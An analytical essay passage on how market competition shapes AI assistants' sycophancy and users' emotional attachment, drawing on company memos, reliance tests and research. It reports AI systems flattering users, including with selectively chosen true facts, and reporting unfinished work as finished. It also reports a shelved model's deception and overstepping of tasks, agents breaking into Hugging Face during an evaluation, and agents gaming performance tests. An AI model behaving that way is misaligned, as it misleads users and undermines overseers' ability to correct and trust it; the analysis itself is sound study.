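In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This episode fits the argument more closely than any other because OpenAI had made its model less validating, users liked it less, and a senior manager cited competition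 as the reason to win them back.

The goal didn't include a method, though. Daily active users measures how many people use ChatGPT each day, not how long they use it. OpenAI could raise the number by getting someone who asks for recipes twice a week to come every day, and faster answers might do that as well as flattery would. A company spokesperson said OpenAI tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show that, but the April update had also done well on daily return.

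The most attached users probably mattered little to this goal. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, and 5% of that is at least 10 million. A company pursuing this goal would care much more about making many people slightly fonder of its assistant than about making a few people devoted to it.

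OpenAI's other decisions that month pointed in both directions.

| October 2025 | Decision | Fits the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | OpenAI updates the default model to recognise distress and calm such conversations | No |
| Mid-October | Altman says ChatGPT can be more like a friend again, and announces erotica for adults | Yes |
| During the month | Turley declares the Code Orange | Yes |
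| 27 October | OpenAI publishes a revised *Model Spec*, its rules for how models should behave | No |

In the same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for every new model. The safety and product staff seem to have had different goals, and neither group clearly won. OpenAI made the default warmer without returning to GPT-4o's manner, and it kept the new tests. It therefore only partly kept to its less validating model, which is not enough to refute step 5.

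### Personality as a setting

OpenAI responded to complaints about coldness partly by letting people choose the assistant's manner. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, including a cynic and a listener. By November 2025 the choices included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and in December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

OpenAI's public reason for the controls was that people want different things from an assistant, and the experiments on friendliness support this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI hoped the controls would keep users coming back. A candid setting gives users who dislike flattery less reason to leave, so the controls protect OpenAI's market share even when they make the assistant more honest for the people who use them.

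OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a month after the Code Orange, and advertised it as warmer by default. The default is better evidence of OpenAI's approach to personality than the settings menu, because many people never open the menu and so get the default.

Making an assistant warmer by default could carry more risk than letting users adjust its warmth. In experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, instructing a model to be warm reduced its accuracy less than training it to be warm. If the companies' warmth settings work through written instructions, they may have the same advantage. A setting would then be the better way to satisfy people who want a friend, although it still leaves the choice to the people whom validation may harm most.

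### The "code red" and memory

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff in a "code red" memo to put speed, reliability and personalisation ahead of advertising. Newsday reported the memo, citing the Wall Street Journal. The same day, Turley posted publicly about making ChatGPT "even more intuitive and personal".

Personalisation was one of three priorities, and any user would welcome the other two. In the memo, OpenAI also delayed its health and shopping agents and Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares updates for each user from the information ChatGPT has about them. Postponing Pulse would have been an odd choice if OpenAI had planned to use that information to lock users in. The code red supports step 2, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would sacrifice users' interests to compete.

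All four of the largest consumer companies expanded memory during 2025.

| Company | What it added in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | From January, Meta AI remembered details from private chats |
| OpenAI | From April, ChatGPT drew on all of a user's past conversations |
| Google | From August, Gemini drew on past chats by default |
| Anthropic | From September, Claude had memory for business teams, and from October for paying individuals |

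The sequence fits the argument, but we would also expect it if companies added memory simply because it is useful. The companies say that it saves people from repeating themselves, and users ask for it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to look at how easily people can move their memories to another assistant. The download and import tools available by autumn 2026 make it harder to argue that memory was mainly a way to lock users in, though they don't prove that the companies showed restraint.

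Anthropic gave Claude's memory feature to business teams before individuals, which suggests that it wanted Claude to keep track of projects more than to remember personal details.

### Companion characters

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character whose affection grew as users gave her more attention, unlocking more intimate behaviour. This is the clearest example of designing for attachment among companies that train leading models. xAI had a much smaller audience than ChatGPT, and a romantic character gave it something that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't sell.

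Meta has offered AI characters since September 2023, when its models were far behind the leading ones. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how the company has selected versions of these characters based on user engagement. Like Pi, the characters show that companies may sell companionship when their models are behind as well as when they are level with competitors', so capability commoditization can't be the whole cause.

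In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Character.AI went further, although companionship is its main product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, and it cited questions from regulators. It said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. Through this decision it lost some of the users that, according to the argument, it should have fought hardest to keep. This conflicts with the simple form of the argument, in which only users' preferences matter, but a company can want attached users and still decide that some of them are too risky to keep.

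### ChatGPT's abandoned adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer sexually explicit conversations to adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to early 2026. In late March it shelved the feature with no new date. It said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding.

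The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several other reasons for the decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used explicit data to reverse this, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The company's outside advisers warned of unhealthy attachments. Some employees doubted that the work served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside".

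The system that estimates users' ages was also wrong about 10% of the time. If it was wrong equally often about teenagers, it would have let about 100,000 of every million teenage users into the adult mode.

The announcement fits the argument, since it came in the same month as the Code Orange. The retreat is a counterexample, but a weak one. The investors objected that the feature would earn little, so they weren't asking OpenAI to give up a large profit for its users' sake. A company that drops an unprofitable form of attachment may still pursue a profitable one. The episode does show that people other than users can block a product, and that here they worried about attachment itself. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) likewise reports staff concern about unhealthy attachment to AI.

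### Rules against fostering reliance

Two of the leading companies have published rules that forbid the predicted behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their real interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to.

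OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. They should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model. With teenagers, they should also not take part in romantic role-play or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT reminds people to take a break during long sessions, which OpenAI said in December 2025 was meant to keep their time with it "intentional and balanced".

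On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, which include human agency and care. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and their instructions are usually the clearest sign of that. This is hard to apply when a lonely man asks ChatGPT to be devoted to him and to miss him when he is gone, because his instruction is clear but following it may deepen his dependence.

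A company gives up little by publishing such a rule unless the rule reduces usage, so the product's behavior is better evidence. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite the new rules. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

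On the day of the launch, Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teenage version proved that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The Institute's results count against the first claim, because if the friend-like manner survives a rule that forbids it, OpenAI can't simply switch it off. The second claim is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI permits some behaviour with adults that it considers too risky for teenagers. Profit is one explanation. Another is that adults are entitled to make choices, such as whether to drink alcohol, that we would not leave to a 14-year-old.

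### What the GPT-6 reliance scores measure

OpenAI tests its models on emotional reliance before release. The original test, described in an addendum to GPT-5's system card in October 2025, used another model to check whether replies broke the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". In August 2026 OpenAI added separate tests for users under 18. In the first results from those tests, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the new models and their GPT-5.5 predecessors.

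GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the test for minors: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. Emotional reliance improved less. OpenAI ran the test with its protections for teenagers switched on.

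The score measures how often the model's replies stayed within OpenAI's rules for teenagers, not how many teenagers became attached to it. Even if every reply followed the rules, with no claims to have feelings and with recommendations to see friends, a 15-year-old could still come to depend on the model because its replies are kind and it is always available. To measure attachment, OpenAI would need to follow teenagers over time.

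OpenAI also chose hard cases from real use, so the scores aren't rates of failure in ordinary conversation. If one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those in the test, and the model makes no mistakes in the rest, a score of 0.82 would mean 18 bad replies in every 100,000 conversations, and a score of 0.88 would mean 12.

In July 2026 a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, did worse on emotional reliance than ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, scoring 0.82 against 0.88, or 50% more failures, according to OpenAI. The company had built the test around cases that the earlier voice mode handled badly, which ought to have favoured the new model. On self-harm the new model improved, from 0.89 to 0.96. A company that treated reliance as its first priority would have found the model hard to release, but one that weighed several risks together might reasonably have gone ahead.

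Another of OpenAI's tests simulates conversations with a difficult user and reports the share of the model's messages that follow the rules. This score can make a model look safer than it would seem to a user. If 95% of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one that breaks the rules. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make that chance lower.

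On these simulated conversations, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors. Many teenagers presumably talk to a cheaper model than Astra, so Astra's improvement may not reach them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update with its own section on users under 18, came out on 7 October, the same day as the Youth AI Safety Institute's rating. OpenAI's results and the Institute's are compatible, because a model can break the company's rules less often than its predecessor and still break them too often for an outside tester to accept.

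### Other reasons to hold back

Several of the decisions that don't fit the argument can be explained without assuming concern for users. These explanations predict different things, so we can partly tell them apart.

If fear of lawsuits were the main cause, companies would act first on minors and acute danger, where courts are most likely to find them liable, and would mostly leave ordinary adults' attachment alone. Character.AI's ban, the suspension of Meta's characters for teenagers and much of what OpenAI did after August 2025 fit this pattern. By March 2026, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, and OpenAI had listed them for investors among the top risks to its business, The Next Web reports. But lawsuits don't explain GPT-5's less validating default. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued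 later in the month GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI had trained the model well before then.

The ridicule that followed the April update is a better explanation for GPT-5. OpenAI is open about this kind of motive. Its *Model Spec* (2025) lists three aims for its models' behaviour, and the third is to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". This motive is likely to restrain flattery that outsiders can see and mock more than the subtler flattery in private conversations.

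Scarce computing power may have caused some of the companies' restraint. In the same week that OpenAI shelved the adult mode, it closed Sora, a video app that used a lot of computing for the revenue it brought in. GPT-6 Sol's answers to a set of health questions were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Shorter answers and reminders to take a break save the company money as well as users' time, so they don't show by themselves whether a company is trying to help users or reduce its spending. Scarce computing is a poor explanation for the end of the adult mode, because a model doesn't have to be large or expensive to write erotica. A shortage of engineers' time is more likely, since OpenAI had delayed the feature earlier in March to work on higher priorities.

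The turn towards business customers explains more of what happened in 2026. Large customers such as banks don't want their supplier in the news for explicit chats. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and be sold to companies. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, covers professional work, factuality, coding and computer use. It has a section on "collaboration style" but none on friendship.

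This is still competition, but for buyers who care much less about warmth and flattery than assumed in step 5. The more of OpenAI's revenue comes from these buyers, the less the argument should apply, unless the company tunes its consumer app separately.

We know much more about OpenAI's reasons than about other companies', because its employees talk to reporters and several of its memos have leaked. If Google or Meta had declared a "Code Orange", it might have stayed secret. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how much OpenAI differs from its rivals, both in trying to increase daily users and in arguing internally about whether to do so.

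### Who sells warmth and who sells work

| Company | Main appeal | Nearest it comes to selling attachment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An assistant for everyone, increasingly for work | A warmer default and controls for warmth |
| Anthropic | Work, especially programming | Memory |
| Google | An assistant that knows a user's email, photos and searches | Memory |
| Microsoft | A personable assistant attached to office software | An animated character, Mico |
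| Meta | An assistant inside social apps | Characters tuned for engagement |
| xAI | A blunt, irreverent assistant | Romantic companions |

Companies also market candour, mostly as an optional setting. OpenAI offers a candid personality, and in October 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a "real talk" style that challenges what the user says. Anthropic instead presents honesty as part of Claude's character. xAI advertises Grok as a truth-seeker but also sells Ani, a companion designed to act devoted to the user.

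Companies' strategies for general assistants are converging. Nearly all of these assistants now remember their users and speak in a friendly way by default, and several let users adjust how they speak. This fits the drift towards friendliness that Kirk and colleagues measured, and roughly matches what Hotelling's model predicts for products that most people use for free.

Microsoft and OpenAI have declined to offer romance, at least for now, while xAI sells it. The companies that refuse have large business customers to lose, and xAI had few when it launched Ani. If xAI wins more of them, its decision to keep or drop Ani will be a better test of whether such customers deter companies from selling romance than anything its rivals have published.

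## What does this pressure mean for alignment?

OpenAI has defended counting return visits by arguing that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is often true. If a return visit were always good evidence that the assistant had served its user, competition for users would push companies towards alignment, and a charming manner would do little harm. How competition affects alignment therefore depends largely on when return visits are good evidence of this.

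A return visit is evidence that an assistant served a user well only if well-served users come back more often than badly served ones. Suppose an assistant serves half its users well and half badly. The table uses invented return rates for three tasks.

| Task | Well-served users who return | Badly served users who return | Chance that a returning user was well served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | 90% | 30% | 75% |
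| Judging a business plan | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Taking sides in a quarrel | 70% | 80% | 47% |

If a company selects for return visits, its assistant will get better at fixing programs, no better at helping with business plans, and slightly worse at advising on quarrels, because users it wrongly sides with are a little more eager to come back. Good help can also reduce return visits. A woman who settles a dispute with her landlord in one evening may not open the app again for a month.

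Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to the present, is one reason the rates can come out like this. Suppose praise for a short story gives its author 3 units of pleasure tonight but takes away 5 next month, when a magazine rejects a story she could have fixed. If she counts anything in the future at half its value, tonight she compares 3 with 2.5 and chooses praise. Last week, when both were in the future, she would have compared 1.5 with 2.5 and chosen criticism. Both are her preferences, but a usage log records only tonight's. By this reasoning, renewing a subscription after a year is better evidence of what she wants in the long run than opening an app at midnight, unless she renews because leaving has become too hard.

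Preference training has a similar bias. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that raters judge a reply as soon as they have read it, while regret or progress towards a goal shows up weeks later. Companies could follow up with users, but the results would be sparse and noisy, so training relies on immediate ratings, which are plentiful. The paper also cites a study in which people readily took personal advice from assistants but were no better off for it.

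Some users, like the café owner who blames the wet summer, never learn that the advice was bad. Harm from many small nudges over several weeks is especially hard to trace to the assistant, and tests that examine one conversation at a time won't detect it.

Users don't weigh other people's losses when they choose an assistant. If an assistant persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, he may be pleased with the advice for the rest of his life, but the person harmed is his sister, who isn't the customer. Better information would not solve this problem, because even a far-sighted and perfectly informed user might keep returning for such advice.

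In all these cases, the problem is the goal the company chose. A company with perfect control over its models could still train them to get users to return, and better training methods would only help it achieve that goal more precisely.

### Heavy use and confiding

If return visits reliably indicated benefit, we might expect the heaviest users to be doing well. The largest study of this question, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined ChatGPT usage data with the month-long trial. For the first part, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, so that nobody had to read them. They also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, including 1,743 power users, who had been among the thousand heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

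Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group of heavy users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey was a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for a month. People who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. The link with dependence was about three times as strong as the link with loneliness, on scales of similar length.

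However, the researchers did not set how long each person talked. They adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, but that can't account for events during the month. If a participant's marriage broke down in the second week, she might well have talked to ChatGPT more and ended the month lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample.

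Fang and colleagues did assign the kind of chatbot at random, and their results are more reassuring. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 minutes typing. For the same amount of use, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. Comparing people at the same amount of use is a little risky because the voice itself made people talk longer. Still, the trial gives little support to the idea that an engaging manner makes ordinary people dependent within a month.

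People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so people can apparently come to rely on an assistant without confiding in it.

The trial provides much less evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because participants averaged just over five minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial measured "dependence" with a questionnaire about needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. The average score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5, which is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

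Companion apps attract more intense use. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, combined survey answers with other evidence on how people used Character.AI. According to Stanford (2026), users who shared more sensitive information with their companions tended to report lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. Intense use was also associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, especially those who came for companionship. But some intense users were doing well, including those who took pride in their use or found it meaningful.

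The researchers suspect that confiding in a chatbot helps less because the chatbot has no life of its own to share in return. People may also confide because something painful has happened to them. Suppose people in trouble rate their lives 4 out of 10 if they tell nobody and 5 if they tell a chatbot, while people without troubles rate theirs 7 and have little to tell. In a survey, the people who confide would appear less happy than those who don't, even though confiding had helped them all.

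The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests causation rather than just correlation, though it includes the word "may". Following the same people over time can help establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. PsyPost describes one such study, which found signs that loneliness leads people to companion chatbots and that using them may then worsen their loneliness. The researchers called the analysis exploratory and advised caution.

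Kirk and colleagues have better evidence of causation because they set their chatbot's friendliness at random, but they found that users grew sadder at saying goodbye to it rather than that their lives got worse. For now, heavy use is poor evidence of benefit and only suggestive evidence of harm. To find out whether its heaviest users are benefiting or being harmed, a company would have to ask them repeatedly how they are doing, for longer than a month.

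### False certainty without carelessness

Even careful users may not notice when an assistant is misleading them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model of a user who draws exactly the right conclusion from whatever she believes about her evidence, and found that she can still become certain of something false.

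In their model, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out undecided. They are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her one. When it replies impartially, it picks the fact at random. When it replies sycophantically, it tells her whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

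If she trusts the chatbot, each fact multiplies her odds for one answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more facts on one side than the other take her from even odds to 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, which is over 99% certainty. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. She almost never became 99% sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but she did so half the time with one that always flattered her. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

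Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the problem but does not end it. Suppose she has come to believe that vaccines are dangerous, and says so. A fact picked at random would support her 40% of the time. But a flatterer has two facts to choose from, and the chance that at least one of them supports her is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. She therefore hears more support for her false belief than against it, and every word of it is true. If only a share π of replies are sycophantic, she hears support

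0.40 + 0.24π

of the time, which passes one half when π exceeds about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that puts the rate for leading models at 50% to 70%, though only as a rough guide.

The researchers also tried warning the user that the chatbot may be flattering her. This helps a lot, because she can then estimate how often it does so. If it flatters her more than about 60% of the time, she tends to notice and stop trusting it. At moderate rates, she still goes wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. A truthful flatterer misled the warned user more than a lying one did, probably because carefully chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery. This is a problem for market discipline, because users would find it hardest to punish an assistant that made only accurate statements but selected them with a moderate bias.

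The model leaves out most of what protects people in practice. Its user has no doctor, friends or newspaper, and she never sees the consequences of her beliefs. Real chatbots also volunteer objections, which is probably why people's choices became less polarised in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. So we can't use the simulations to estimate how often false certainty occurs, but they do show that users need not be lazy or foolish to fall into it. An accountant whose case helped motivate the paper came to believe that he lived in a false universe, and he kept spiralling even after he began to suspect his chatbot of flattering him.

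### Can rival assistants correct one another?

A user who can't fully trust any one assistant may still be better off with several to choose from. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a user with several competing assistants, all misaligned, does nearly as well as she would with one perfectly aligned assistant.

Their example is a doctor whose medical assistants come from drug companies. Each assistant's objective includes both the patient's recovery and the doctor prescribing its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug, and each company gains b when the doctor prescribes its drug. If prescribing a drug is worth u to her, it is worth u + b/2 to the companies on average. The companies' biases add the same amount to both drugs, so they don't affect which drug is best.

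The theorem generalises this. It requires weights w, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u

for every action the user might take and every state of the world, where U₁, U₂ and so on are the providers' interests. The largest gap between the two sides is called ε.

The proof is easiest to follow when the user tries every assistant and then chooses one. Suppose she ends up worse off than she would be with an aligned assistant. Any provider could then win her over by offering one. If none of them does, each must prefer the current outcome, so that outcome must also be better on any weighted average of their interests. But one such average approximately matches her own interest, which the aligned assistant would serve better. This contradiction means that she can't end up more than 2ε worse off than she would be with an aligned assistant.

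Flattery doesn't cancel out in this way if every provider has the same bias. Suppose the user's interest runs from 0 to 1, and every provider gains an extra 0.2 whenever she goes ahead with the plan she already favoured. Any average of their interests contains the same 0.2. The constant can offset half of this, which makes ε equal to 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that she comes within 0.2 of the best result. Adding a hundred more providers with the same bias would not improve this guarantee. Adding one with a bias of only 0.05 would tighten it to 0.05, so in this model a single fairly candid company can help a great deal.

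The evidence so far points to a shared bias. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that all 54 models it tested, from American, Chinese and French companies, leaned towards the user. Some leaned further than others, which leaves some room for a company to offer a more candid assistant.

Collina and colleagues suggest that their condition could also be met by luck, if every company aims at the user's interest and misses in its own random direction. The average across many companies would then be close to the user's interest. For a decision with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula gives 415 companies as enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, and in their experiments well-chosen weights did much better than a plain average. But random misses are a poor description of flattery, because companies that all train on human approval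 will tend to miss in the same direction.

The theorem also assumes that the user can work out which assistant serves her best and then uses it perfectly. A user who could do that would have little to fear from flattery. And the providers in the theorem care about what she does, as a drug company does, whereas a company selling subscriptions cares mainly about whether she stays. Such a company can keep her with praise if she mistakes praise for quality, so it has to serve her well only if she judges quality accurately, which the theorem assumes she does.

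A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different interests. It shows that if companies can tailor their assistants to each person, then under a similar condition each user does about as well as she would with an aligned assistant that knew only what the providers all know. This result can fail badly if each company has to offer everyone the same assistant.

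Suppose Ann and Ben need the same piece of information. One company gains 1 if Ann learns it and 3 if Ben does not, while the other gains 1 if Ben learns it and 3 if Ann does not. If each company must give everyone the same answer, informing one person informs both, so both companies keep their answers vague and nobody learns anything. With tailored assistants, each company would inform the person it benefits from informing. Personalisation also protects existing users when a newcomer with unusual interests joins the market.

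An assistant has to know who it is talking to before it can tailor anything, so memory has a benefit that is missing from the lock-in argument. But users in the model can switch assistants freely. If switching itself leaves Ann worse off by s, she will move to a rival's aligned assistant only if it benefits her by more than s. The proof then no longer rules out an assistant that falls short of the aligned one by s. Memory could therefore strengthen the guarantee by allowing personalisation and weaken it by making Ann less willing to switch. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of her history she can take with her.

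### When users defend a flawed model

AI safety researchers call a model corrigible if it lets its developers correct it or shut it down. They usually worry that the model itself might resist, but its users can also resist on its behalf, even if it does nothing to encourage them.

Users' attachment to a model can make its flaws more expensive to fix. In a hypothetical case, a company's model has a flaw that costs $10 million a year in lawsuits and lost reputation, and engineers could fix it for $2 million. However, the fix would change the model's manner, and 40% of the subscribers who are attached to the model would cancel. Each of them pays $240 a year. With 10,000 attached subscribers, the company would lose about $1 million in annual revenue, so it would still make the repair. With 100,000, it would lose $9.6 million, bringing the total cost to $11.6 million, more than the flaw costs.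 If 10,000 people become attached each month, the repair stops paying for itself after a little over eight months.

If a flaw takes a year to discover, the company may therefore no longer want to fix it. In deciding whether a fix is profitable, the company counts harm to users only when it leads to a lawsuit or bad press, so a fix can still be worthwhile long after it has become unprofitable.

Only modest evidence suggests that ordinary users would react this way. In Phang and colleagues' survey, both power users and the comparison group were sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and power users found such changes only slightly more distressing. The protests over GPT-4o are stronger evidence because they delayed a correction, keeping a more flattering model available to subscribers for about six more months.

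User attachment makes some flaws in a model harder to correct than others. Engineers may be able to stop a model from writing insecure code without changing its personality, and the users attached to it will hardly notice. But if the flaw is that the model flatters them, they will object to the correction. Over several generations, the models that inspire the most attachment may also stay in service longest, for reasons unrelated to their safety.

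User protest can also be useful, because users sometimes notice a real loss that the company's tests missed. A company that dismissed every complaint as emotional attachment would lose that information.

### The case that markets reward alignment

Some customers lose money when a model misbehaves, which gives them a reason to pay for a better one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency would pay for the mistake. A safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

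The AI company may invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and it assumes that safety work never makes the assistant less useful. The model also fits flattery poorly, because a travel agency has no accident to pay for if its customers enjoy being told that they have chosen a wonderful hotel.

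*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers AI agents that divert computing power from the work their owners want, for instance to game a performance test. The agents' objective combines their firm's profit with the test score. When many agents divert computing power, useful AI work becomes scarce and an additional unit of it becomes more profitable, so some agents return to it.

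But in Pinter's model, diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. Expecting a disaster makes honest work less rewarding, while an agent still gets its score, so more agents divert capacity and the risk rises further. The economy can settle at a low or high level of misbehaviour. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with little diversion. This is a weak test because AI models were estimating how far AI models can be trusted, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

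OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, is a recent example of a company putting alignment ahead of a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to Reuters. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

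In April 2025, OpenAI's testers said a model felt off, but the company released it because the usage figures were good. In September 2026, it held back a flagship model even though competition was at least as strong. That decision counts against any version of step 5 in which commercial pressure always overrides other concerns.

The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model over flattery. Business customers would hate a model that deceives or ignores limits, so caution and commercial interest favored roughly the same decision. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another embarrassment, because in July 2026 its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Pinter uses that attack as an example of the harm that one firm's agents can do to others. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Holding back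 a model that users clearly preferred, solely because it flattered them, would be stronger evidence.

### How far flattery resembles other failures

Flattery is an unusual failure because the person it harms may enjoy it. This isn't true of most failures that worry safety researchers, so competition can affect those failures differently.

| Failure | Do users like it? | When does the customer find out? | Likely effect of competition |
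|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Often | Late or never | Can encourage it |
| Reporting unfinished work as finished | Only until they find out | When someone checks | Discourages it where checking is cheap |
| Going beyond its authority | Rarely | When damage appears, perhaps to someone else | Discourages it in part |
| A rare catastrophe | No | Too late | Very little |

The process that teaches a model to flatter can also produce other faults. Training rewards whatever looks good to a person or passes a program's checks, so a model can learn to please the person without helping them, or to pass the tests without solving the problem. A laboratory that can't remove flattery, which is common and fairly easy to measure, should not be confident that it has removed rarer faults that a model has some reason to hide. Success in removing flattery would be less informative than failure, because a polite,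 candid manner in conversation is little evidence of how a model behaves when it is working alone with access to a company's servers.

Commercial pressure does much less to encourage faults such as deleting users' files or giving false reports, because customers who discover them have a reason to leave at once. The worry that users will reward a fault by coming back therefore applies mostly to flattery and related traits. Attachment is an exception, because users who defend a model for its warmth also defend its other faults.

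Longer tasks could make these failures more alike. A programmer who asks for one function can test it within a minute, but someone who delegates a month of work will check only a sample. She has to rely on the assistant's own account of the rest, and a confident, friendly report of success may keep her subscribing for as long as undeserved praise would.

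## Which rules and remedies would change the incentive?

The proposed remedies act on the steps after step 1. Nobody is likely to tackle the problem at step 1 by keeping rival models unequal, because people benefit from having several good assistants to choose from.

| Remedy | What it changes | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Portable memory | What a user loses by leaving | 4 |
| Published tests and audits | Whether buyers can compare assistants on honesty | 2 and 3 |
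| Conduct rules | Which designs a company may use | 5 |
| Liability | What a harmful design costs the company | 5 |
| Later measures of success | What the company trains and selects for | 5 |

### Making memory portable

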